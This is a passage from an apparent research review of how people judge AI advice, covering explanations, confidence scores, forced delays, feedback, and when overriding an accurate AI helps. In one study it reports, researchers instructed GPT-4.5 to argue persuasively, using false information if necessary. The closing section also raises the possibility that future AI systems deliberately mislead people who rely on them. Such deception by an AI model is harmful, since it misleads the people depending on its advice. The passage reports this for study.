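Designers have tried to help users with explanations, confidence displays, enforced delays and training. Accuracy alone can't show whether such an aid taught users to judge advice. According to the model in *Beyond AI advice*, anything that makes users accept more advice raises accuracy when the AI is much better than they are, and anything that makes them reject more raises accuracy when the AI is worse. An aid improves discrimination only if it widens the gap between users' acceptance rates for correct and incorrect advice. If both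 rates rise or fall together, the aid has only changed how willing users are to accept advice in general.

### Explanations

An explanation is meant to show the AI's reasoning so that users can reject advice that rests on bad reasoning. This works only if users read each explanation critically. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely do, because it takes effort. Instead, people form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve. They would then accept more of the AI's advice, both correct and incorrect.

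Even careful readers can misjudge AI advice. Fok and Weld point out that an AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and that a bad reason can tempt readers to reject a correct one.

In their used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues showed some of the 240 participants only the AI's overall verdict on the asking price. A second group also saw an explanation, and a third also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. A fourth group saw everything, with an explanation for each verdict. The researchers expected people to look harder when the two separate verdicts conflicted. The last two columns below are calculated from the acceptance rates.

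| What participants saw | Accuracy | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 61.8% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72.1% | 63.6% | 0.24 | −0.47 |
| Overall verdict, explained | 63.9% | 71.9% | 60.0% | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| All verdicts, explained | 66.9% | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.38 | −0.56 |

Because participants saw the advice first, d' partly reflects what they knew about car prices. But the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the groups should have had similar knowledge and the rows are still comparable. From the top row to the bottom, accuracy rose by five points and people became clearly more willing to accept advice. The differences in d' are small enough to be due to chance. All four groups still scored below the AI's 75% accuracy.

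Showing people the separate verdicts changed their decisions only when the verdicts agreed. It then raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, and of incorrect advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. People seem to have treated the agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model. Agreement didn't make the AI more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the listings so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not its separate verdicts agreed.

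Disagreement between the verdicts had no effect on participants' decisions. It is harder to fault them for this, because disagreement was as uninformative as agreement and they got no feedback after each decision on whether they had been right. People might learn to use such conflicts in a system where disagreement predicts errors.

### Explanations that let users check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer, and that it hardly matters whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI got there. Suppose an AI's answer is that a maze has a route to the exit. The user can't check this without solving the maze, but if the AI also draws the route, the user can trace it in seconds. If the route runs through a wall, the user knows to solve the maze alone.

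Users can confirm that an exit is reachable by checking the AI's route to it, but a bad route doesn't prove that no good one exists. If the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them doesn't show that the others are further away. Fok and Weld predict that a single route wouldn't let users verify the answer, but that the shortest routes to all three exits would.

The same format can therefore be useful for one task and useless for another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can settle where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to show that the review is positive, since the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

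Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier studies by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its advice. In the five where it did, the team always beat both partners. In the other 24, the team beat both partners only three times, and in those three it also did so without explanations. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were published, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, two of the studies gave people written arguments about multiple-choice questions on long texts. Fok and Weld counted the arguments as verifiable only in the study where people could interact with the AI, which was also the one where the team beat both partners.

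*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. In one of its experiments, 420 students answered two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then got advice on five of them. GPT-4.5 argued for an answer in a chat of up to five minutes with some students, and only stated the answer to others. The researchers chose which answer the AI would defend and told it to be as persuasive as possible, using false information if necessary.

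The first four pieces of advice were on questions that students had answered very confidently, whether correctly or not. Among students who received no feedback, those who chatted with the AI switched to its answer in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Those who saw only the AI's answer switched 25% of the time when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. d' was therefore about 0.9 with arguments and slightly below zero without them. The arguments made students more willing to switch, and also seem to have helped them judge the advice.

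This analysis was exploratory, and different students heard the correct and incorrect arguments. The benefit also seems to depend on knowing something about the question. In two earlier experiments by Jones and colleagues, the last piece of advice was about a question the student had felt very unsure of, and on that question the AI was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. This limit matters because people mostly ask for advice when they are unsure.

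### The cost of checking

Users may not check advice even when they can. Vasconcelos and colleagues, who ran the maze study that Fok and Weld list, treat this as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents and the AI is right 90% of the time. Someone who checked every answer and corrected every error would earn one extra cent per question on average. If their time is worth $12 an hour, checking pays only if it takes less than three seconds per answer. When it takes longer, skipping the check is sensible, even though some wrong answers will get through. A doctor has far more to lose from an error, so online experiments with low-paid participants may exaggerate how often professionals would skip the check.

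On this account, an explanation helps by making advice easier to check, even if checking still takes some effort. Fok and Weld expect that drawing 90% of the route through a maze might be enough to help. The search results that Jain and colleagues showed their raters, without the AI's verdict, may have helped for the same reason.

### The AI's confidence

Nobody can verify in advance whether a defendant will be rearrested, but an AI can attach a confidence level to its prediction. One useful property of this confidence is calibration, which is how closely it matches the AI's accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) studies another, metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well the confidence separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so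 50% means no separation and 100% means perfect separation.

An AI's confidence can be well calibrated without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, and vice versa. An AI that is right 66% of the time and reports 66% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers are wrong. If it instead reports 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong, it is badly calibrated, but a user who noticed the pattern could catch every error.

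Li and Steyvers calculate how accurate an ideal user would be. This user knows how the AI's confidence relates to its accuracy, and follows the AI whenever it is more likely to be right than the user is. If the user is right with probability p in every case and the AI is right with probability q overall, the ideal user's accuracy is:

accuracy = p × [q × Φ(r) + (1 − q) × Φ(r + s)] + q × [1 − Φ(r)]

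r = [logit(p) − logit(q)] / s − s/2

Here s is the distance between the average confidence of right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. Logit means the logarithm of the odds, and Φ gives the percentage of a bell curve that lies below a given position. Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the user's threshold for following it, and Φ(r + s) is the same share for its wrong answers. With p at 53%, q at 66% and a sensitivity of 99%, only 3.5% of the right answers fall below the threshold, compared with 93% of the wrong ones. The user therefore decides alone in 34% of cases and reaches 82% accuracy overall.

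To test the idea, Li and Steyvers showed 110 people 100 short animations each and asked which of four colours had the most dots. For each animation, participants answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, had a chance to revise their own answer, and then learned the correct one. Each person worked with one of five AIs. The last column shows the formula applied to each group's accuracy before advice.

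| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% | 78% |

In the first four rows, accepting every answer would have given 66%. The rise from 67% to 78% therefore can't come from people simply accepting more advice. They must have chosen better between the AI's answers and their own, which makes this some of the clearest evidence that an aid can improve discrimination. The AI in the bottom row was right much less often than the others, but people did better with it than with any of the first three. (People can slightly beat the "ideal" figure because it assumes that they are equally sure of every answer.)

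However, a sensitivity of 99% would be hard for a real system to achieve. Users most need a warning when the AI is confidently wrong, and Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was a poor indicator of which questions people got right and it got wrong. All five groups also learned the correct answers as they went along, so the experiment can't show whether people would have used the AI's confidence equally well without feedback.

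### The user's own confidence

The AI's confidence is useful only when compared with the user's own. Li and Steyvers note that a user who is guessing should follow the AI even when its confidence is low, so confidence scores that better separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones wouldn't help that user. A user who knows when they are likely to be right can use the AI's low confidence to choose which answers to override.

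He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people logic questions with advice from an AI, and found that those who overrated their own performance took too little of the advice. The researchers also tried a tutorial that showed participants the correct answers and explained why their wrong choices were wrong.

The tutorial made people's views of their own performance much more accurate, but did not significantly improve their reliance or their accuracy overall. People who had overrated themselves relied on the AI more appropriately afterwards, while those who had underrated themselves did worse. He et al. suggest that learning how well they had done made the second group too confident that they were better than the AI. If so, the tutorial mainly changed how readily people accepted the AI's advice, in opposite directions for the two groups. People can judge their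 average score accurately and still not know which of their answers are wrong.

### Making users think first

Another approach is to make people think about the case before they can accept the advice. Doctors already use such "cognitive forcing" methods, including checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues tried three versions with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. In one version, participants had to click a button to see the simulated AI's suggestion. In another, they had to choose an answer first. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. Other groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

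Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the forcing methods than with immediate explanations, though they still accepted some when they would have chosen better alone. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more than people who don't. But accepting fewer wrong suggestions doesn't by itself show that participants got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, since people who had become more reluctant to take any advice would also accept fewer wrong suggestions.

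*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) examined both kinds of mistake in three experiments. People decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. The researchers compared immediate advice with advice that appeared only on request, or only after people gave an answer that differed from the AI's.

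None of the designs that delayed advice significantly changed overall accuracy. People were less likely to follow advice if they saw it only after contradicting it. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. People followed a simple "match" or "mismatch" verdict more often if they had asked for it, but relied less on a similarity score if they had asked for that. Since people chose when to ask, they may have asked mostly when they were unsure.

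General reluctance to accept advice from an AI this accurate lowers the team's accuracy. The AI gives about 12 correct verdicts for every incorrect one, so if a delay lowers acceptance of correct advice by one percentage point, it must lower acceptance of incorrect advice by more than about 12 points to improve the team's accuracy. Forcing methods seem mainly to change how readily users accept advice, whether or not it is correct. They may still suit users who accept too much advice from an AI that isn't much better than they are.

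### What people learn from feedback

Users who are told the correct answer after each decision could learn how accurate the AI is overall, which would change how often they accept its advice. They could also learn where the AI tends to fail, which would help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. And they could get better at the task itself.

In the experiment with 420 students, Jones and colleagues randomly chose who received feedback. For the first four questions, the AI was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it argued against the right answer of which the student had been most confident. Among the 203 students who chatted with the AI, these shares gave that answer up:

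| | AI right on the first four | AI wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

People learned whether to trust the AI when they had feedback, but without it the AI's record made no significant difference. Nearly half of the students without feedback still changed a right answer to follow an AI that had been wrong every time. Jones and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which people could recognise poor human advisers without feedback. In one, advisers guessed the dates of historical events, and a wild guess such as 1450 for the US constitution could show that an adviser was poor. A choice between two options offers fewer such clues, and a fluent argument may hide the ones that remain.

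Feedback did not teach the students to catch an error, though. Those who had learned that the AI was reliable gave up a right answer more often than those who had learned nothing about it. Some trust was reasonable, since the AI had been right on all four earlier questions. But because everyone received wrong advice on the fifth question, the experiment measured how much students trusted the AI, not how well they could judge individual pieces of advice. Feedback about an accurate AI could even make its rare errors harder to catch.

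Feedback can help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice only if the AI's errors follow a pattern they can notice. Experiments in *You Complete Me* (Zhang, Lee and Carter, 2022) suggest that people can notice some patterns. Participants identified objects with an AI assistant whose strengths varied from the same as theirs to completely different. They could tell where it was an expert and where it wasn't, and they improved the team's performance by adjusting their reliance on it within the same task. They also relied on it more when its explanations used "embracing" language and less when they used "distancing" language.

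In a 2019 experiment on people's mental models of an AI, meaning their ideas of when it errs, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found that the AI's errors were easier to learn when they consistently followed a simple rule. Random errors give users no pattern to learn. Learning the task may also matter. Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making* that a mental model of the AI can't by itself explain appropriate reliance. In an experiment with 100 people, they found a relationship between reliance and how much people had learned.

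### Feedback in 74 earlier studies

Most experiments give people little chance to learn to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and recorded what participants could learn from. The typical study had one session, no practice and 30 decisions. Participants were told the outcomes of their decisions in only 10 of the 74 studies.

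The version of August 2026 compares how far teams were ahead of or behind the better partner, again in units of g:

| Studies | Results | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Teams that received explanations without feedback did worse than the better partner alone. When teams received both, the estimated difference was positive, but its interval includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference for teams without explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

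None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave it may have succeeded for other reasons. At least 36 of the 98 results with feedback come from one experiment, in which Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to that of their participants, which makes it much easier for a team to beat both partners. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis 12 times, each time adding one other feature of the studies, and the estimated effect of feedback stayed positive. This makes it somewhat less likely that any one of those features explains the result, but it can't rule out several of them acting together.

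The experiment by Bansal and colleagues also fits the theory poorly. Its participants received feedback, but explanations still gave them no significant further gain.

Because the re-analysis compares only average accuracy, it also can't separate how well people judge the AI's advice from how often they accept it. Just three of the ten feedback studies reported how people's use of the AI changed over time. In three datasets that recorded every decision, Berger and colleagues found that people came to agree more with a better AI if they had informative signals to learn from. They may have become better at judging its advice, or just learned to accept more of it.

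### Designing the AI around its users

If people's habits are hard to change, developers could adapt the AI to them. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) starts from a simple model of a user who keeps their own answer when confident. When unsure, the user accepts the AI's advice with a probability equal to how often the AI has agreed with their confident answers. If the AI has agreed with 80% of those answers, the user accepts its advice 80% of the time when unsure.

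An AI trained to be right in cases where people do poorly may often contradict them in cases where they feel confident, and they may then ignore its advice when they need it. To avoid this, Amin and colleagues train two models. One is trained to imitate people's answers in cases where they tend to be confident, and the other to be right in cases where they tend to be unsure. The user sees the answer from whichever model is more confident.

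The researchers tested this on pictures of everyday objects and dog breeds, with simulated users based on data from real people. Working alone, these users were right 65.1% of the time.

| AI | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained on cases where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

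The two-model system produced the most accurate team, but that team was 7.5 points less accurate than the system alone. Teams using the two single models trained with users in mind were less accurate than that team, but they did better than either partner alone. The most accurate team therefore does not always have complementarity.

Amin and colleagues did not try to improve users' ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Their simulated users accept advice according to their own confidence and how often the AI has agreed with them before, whether or not the advice is right. The method makes useful advice more likely to be accepted, but it also confirms people's confident errors. This does no harm in the simulation, because a confident user would have kept the wrong answer anyway, but a real user might have reconsidered if the AI had disagreed.

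### An experiment that would settle the question

The experiment by Jones and colleagues comes closest to a proper test, because it varied both feedback and whether the AI gave arguments. But people had only four questions to learn from, and the final advice was always wrong. A better experiment would randomly assign people to one of four groups, with or without feedback and with or without explanations. Everyone would know the AI's overall accuracy from the start, so that feedback could teach them something else. The AI would also need to make errors more often in kinds of cases that people could recognise. Otherwise, as Hullman and colleagues' objection implies, we couldn't conclude anything about users from their failure to learn.

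After a long practice phase, everyone would judge new cases without feedback, since they might simply remember the answers to old ones. They would record one judgement before seeing advice that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and another afterwards. Researchers could then calculate d' and c from the cases where the advice disagreed with the initial judgement, and check whether people's initial judgements had also improved.

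The experiment would be large but feasible. About 150 people per group would be enough to detect whether feedback raises d' by 0.3 more with explanations than without them. This assumes that people's true d' varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that each person's test includes 20 disagreements in which only the AI is right and 20 in which only the person is right. At the rates in *Beyond AI advice*, collecting those 40 disagreements would take about 150 test cases per person, probably over several sessions.

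*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received no feedback. It suggests a follow-up that varies the feedback by telling people the true answer, the AI's accuracy, or how both they and the AI did. This would help separate what people learn about the AI from what they learn about themselves.

If d' rose on the fresh cases, and rose most in the group with both feedback and explanations, that would be good evidence for letting trained users judge each piece of advice. If only c changed, it would be simpler to tell people when to defer, or to let a rule decide. If people's initial judgements improved but their d' did not, the training would be most useful to a team whose members judge separately, because more accurate people make the hybrid confirmation tree more accurate.

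## Do overrides still help when the AI is much more accurate?

When an AI makes very few errors, even a user who recognises most of them can lower accuracy by overriding correct advice. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A user who corrects 60% of its errors adds three right decisions, but loses 4.75 by also overriding 5% of its correct advice. On average, the team gets 93.25 cases right, 1.75 fewer than the AI alone.

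### The break-even rate

Let q be the AI's accuracy, s the share of its errors that the user corrects, and f the share of its correct advice that the user wrongly overrides. Overrides raise accuracy if

(1 − q) × s > q × f

so the user breaks even when

f = s × (1 − q) / q

For a user who corrects 60% of errors, the formula gives:

| AI's accuracy | Right decisions gained per 100 cases | Break-even rate of wrong overrides | Net effect if the user wrongly overrides 5% |
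|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 15% | +8.0 |
| 90% | 6 | 6.7% | +1.5 |
| 95% | 3 | 3.2% | −1.75 |
| 99% | 0.6 | 0.6% | −4.35 |

This user's same habits lower accuracy once the AI is right more than about 92% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, even someone who corrected every error would do worse than the AI alone if they overrode more than 5.3% of its correct advice. This user accepts 92.25% of that AI's advice, which is above the 90% minimum any team needs to beat it, and still lowers accuracy.

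Overriding less often would help. Under the signal detection model, a user with the same ability to tell good advice from bad would do best to override an AI that is right 95% of the time only when very sure. This user would correct 27% of the AI's errors and reject 0.6% of its correct advice, for a net gain of about 0.8 cases in 100. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the best possible gain would be about one case in 3,000. A careful user can therefore still improve on a very accurate AI, but only slightly, and only by overriding it very rarely.

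### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Checking becomes less rewarding as errors become rarer. If each check takes two minutes and catches any error present, finding an error takes 40 minutes on average when the AI is right 95% of the time, and more than three hours when it is right 99% of the time. Few people would keep checking carefully for that long without finding an error.

Users also have little to learn from when errors are rare. Someone who learned the outcomes of 50 decisions would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one error by the 95%-accurate AI, but only about a 40% chance with the 99%-accurate AI. Even then, a single error isn't enough to show a pattern.

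People do rely more on an AI when they see it fail less often. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five had failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively. If the AI had kept the success rate they had seen, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. People therefore adjusted in the right direction, but by much less than the difference in the AI's performance. (They had to write their own instructions for the AI, so they may have expected to do worse than in the demonstration.)

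The bids did not differ significantly between failures on simple diagrams and failures on complex ones. But participants never had to find an error themselves, so we can't tell from this experiment whether greater reliance makes the remaining errors harder to catch. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, argue that it does in medicine, because doctors come to trust a system that is usually right, and an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the AI's accuracy.

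### Two suggested answers

Xu and colleagues tried to help people on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before answering. On 122 test questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with it. The AI alone scored 37.7%, so the team's lead amounted to less than one question out of the 122.

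When the AI's own answer was right, the suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, they raised it by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. These results suggest that people adopted right answers when they saw them, but that the suggestions didn't clearly help them catch wrong ones. Xu and colleagues interpret the difference as over-reliance, but over-reliance should have made people less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, and if anything they became slightly more accurate. Participants also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

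In another condition, the model split each question into smaller ones, about nine on average, and gave people the ones where its confidence was low. This helped with searching for facts and with questions about long texts, but not with detecting deception. For example, the model would divide a suspicious conversation about gardening into questions about gardening. None of them was about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so people could not correct the model's judgement on that.

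The participants were not experts, and the AI was far from reliable on these questions, so the results are weaker evidence about experts who check a very accurate AI.

### Expert trivia players

Skilled people did much better in a trivia tournament. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced players who played with 16 AI agents over 24 matches. In one part of the game, an AI teammate could answer on its own unless the players muted it. The AI's recent accuracy best predicted whether they did. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active, although 73% of the muting decisions came later than ideal.

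In the other part, the players agreed on an answer, then saw the answers of two AIs, with explanations and confidence scores, and could change their own. A researcher used recordings of the matches to classify what led players to revise an answer:

| Main reason for the revision | Share of revisions |
|---|---|
| The two AIs agreed | 54.8% |
| The players' own knowledge | 35.0% |
| An AI's explanation | 4.4% |
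| An AI's confidence score | 2.2% |
| An AI's reputation | 2.0% |

The players were wise to pay little attention to the confidence scores, since revisions based on them were right only 52.3% of the time. But agreement could also mislead the players, who usually kept a wrong answer when one AI shared it and the other gave the right one.

The players were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AIs' answers and 81.7% afterwards. An AI picked at random from each team's two was right 59.4% of the time. The teams did much better than either partner alone by this measure, but a random pick is a weak baseline for a team that can compare two AIs. Always picking the better of the two answers would have given 77.6%, and the most accurate of the 16 agents scored about 80% on the tournament's questions, so the teams' lead over the best available AI was probably small.

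The AIs also made many errors, partly because the question writers had set out to exploit their weaknesses, so players had many chances to learn which one to trust. When the two AIs disagreed and one was right, the share of cases in which teams chose the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Players might not have learned this if the AIs had been wrong only once in a hundred questions.

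### Court review of default judgments

In a study of default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant doesn't respond to a claim, the AI was right about 93% of the time. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, asked 66 law students to check debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements. They compared students working alone with students who saw an AI's recommendation on each requirement, along with quotations from the case files that they could check.

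Averaged over the seven requirements, students alone were right 88.4% of the time, the AI alone 92.7%, and students with the AI 93.7%. Students were also 26% faster with the AI. The team beat the AI on six of the seven requirements, but its lead was not statistically significant.

Worledge and colleagues report that assisted students caught most of the AI's errors. Their accuracy figures imply that the AI made roughly 104 errors in 1,428 decisions and the team about 90. If the students caught more than half of the 104, they must also have overridden around 40 or more correct recommendations. That is about 3% of the AI's correct advice, and someone who catches half of its errors would break even by overriding about 4%. So although the students caught many errors, their net gain was very small, as the break-even formula predicts for an AI this accurate.

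### Clinicians and language models

In most recent trials that tested both doctors using a language model and the model alone, doctors did better with the model than without it but did not beat the model alone. Everett and colleagues found the same. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues and one of the first of this kind, showed no clear improvement when doctors used the model. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 clinicians difficult kidney cases and found a large gap between clinicians with AI and the AI alone.

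| Trial | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who answered first | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

(The first two trials graded the whole of a doctor's reasoning. The kidney trial counted an answer as right if the correct diagnosis was among the clinician's top three.)

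The kidney trial had a judgement-first design, so it shows where the clinicians fell short of GPT-5. In 178 cases they were wrong at first and the AI's suggestion was right, but they corrected only 85. This is striking because they could list three diagnoses, so they could often have added the AI's without dropping their own favourite. Only one of 69 right answers was lost to a wrong suggestion. But those 69 seem to include every answer that was right at first, even where the AI was also right, so they don't show how well clinicians resisted bad advice.

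Accepting more of the AI's suggestions would have helped these clinicians. Bentegeac and colleagues focus instead on how the advice is presented and on training in using AI. They cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which doctors who had taken a course on using AI scored 71.4% with a language model, compared with 42.6% without one. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the course from the effect of the AI.

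*AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several of these trials and a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies by Liu and colleagues likewise found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

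### Adding to a plan instead of overriding it

Doctors can also combine their judgement with an AI's in a treatment plan, which can include suggestions from both. A revised version of the paper by Wu and colleagues reports a trial in which 101 US physicians wrote plans for cases that general doctors had referred to specialists. Plans scored higher for including appropriate actions and leaving out inappropriate ones, and a severe error counted 24 times as much as a mild one.

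Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than physicians with conventional resources, but scored lower than the leading AI models alone. They often left out good recommendations the AI had made. If they had added all of its recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' plans and GPT-5.4's advice.

This is a sign of complementary knowledge, but it doesn't depend on anyone judging the advice well. Adding everything works because omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors across the AI systems that Wu and colleagues tested. A longer plan can fix an omission, but a doctor answering a yes-or-no question has to choose. The scoring also ignored financial costs, so it may rate plans with many extra tests higher than a hospital would.

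### A trial without an AI-alone arm

The largest trial of AI in breast screening couldn't test complementarity. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each woman's scans. In the other, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists would read them and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

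| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in detection was statistically significant, and the AI also reduced the radiologists' workload. The trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more in cancers found between screenings, but the apparent fall of 12% could be due to chance. The trial is strong evidence of augmentation because random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed in other ways, and the women were ordinary screening participants rather than cases picked for an experiment.

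But the trial didn't measure how the AI would have done alone. The results fit an AI that would have detected 75% of the cancers while clearing as many healthy women, in which case the team beat both partners, but they also fit one that would have detected 85%, in which case the radiologists missed cancers by overriding the AI. The trial also can't separate the benefit of the AI's help with detection from that of sending the right scans to two readers.

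*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question for practice is whether doctors with AI do better than doctors without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without. But a hospital deciding whether to let doctors override the AI also needs to know how often the AI alone includes the correct diagnosis in its top three.

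Better diagnoses on test cases may not lead to better health either. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had help from a language model and 2.0% of the others, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. Because failures were rare, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

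### The case that review becomes a net cost

This evidence could mean that human review does more harm than good once an AI is accurate enough. The break-even rate falls as the AI improves, so people would have to override it less often to avoid doing harm. The clinicians in the kidney trial overrode the AI far too often, although they knew it was capable. The bids in the diagram experiment also suggest that people adjust too little to differences in an AI's accuracy.

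If people's overrides are right as often as they are wrong, the team is only as accurate as the AI alone, but the organisation still has to pay for the reviewers' time. It might do better to let the AI decide most cases and have reviewers spend the time saved on cases where people are known to be more accurate than the AI.

This argument is weaker for the most accurate systems because these studies didn't test any. Among the AIs tested on questions with clear right answers, the one in the court study was the most accurate, at about 93%, and the team did slightly better than it did. Newer models have overtaken the ones in all of these studies. The arithmetic assumes people would keep the same habits with a better AI, but they might learn to override it less.

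### The case that review keeps its value

The break-even formula assumes that every error is equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer costs k times as much as wrongly overriding a right one, the formula becomes

f = k × s × (1 − q) / q

Suppose missing an AI error does 10 times as much harm as wrongly overriding correct advice (k = 10). A user who corrects 60% of the errors made by a 95% accurate AI can then wrongly override up to 32% of its correct advice before doing more harm than good. If the AI is 99% accurate, that limit falls to 6%. Review can therefore be justified even when it lowers accuracy, if the errors it corrects are much more harmful than the ones it introduces.

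However, a mistaken override causes a false alarm if it adds a warning and a miss if it cancels one. When misses are much worse than false alarms, a hospital has good reason to let people add to the AI's warnings and to be much stricter about letting them cancel one.

The court study shows how misleading accuracy can be. Most requests met most of the requirements, so a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would have been right about 94% of the time, as often as the students with the AI. But that reviewer would have caught no defects. In 18 of the reviews, the creditor had asked for more money than the original complaint allowed. Students working alone caught 61% of these errors, and students with the AI caught 94%. Catching these errors matters much more to the people who would have had to pay than a point of average accuracy does.

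A person may also know something that the AI doesn't, as the call workers in Allegheny County did. This advantage needn't shrink as the AI gets better at using its data. If anything, a larger share of the AI's remaining errors will come from facts missing from the data, and an informed person is best placed to correct those errors. The advantage disappears if the organisation gives the AI the same facts.

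Review is also more useful when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for such tasks. Their AI helped most with requirements that meant searching many pages for a particular fact, such as the balance of a debt. Students using the AI, whose quotations showed them where to look, made 62% fewer errors on the debt-balance requirement and finished 30% faster.

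Jain and colleagues give two more reasons for keeping people involved. Some questions are about what people want, and an AI can't answer those more accurately than the people themselves. Future AI systems might also deliberately mislead the people who rely on them, even if their past advice was accurate. These reasons support keeping some human judgement, but they don't show that people should be free to override an AI on ordinary factual questions.

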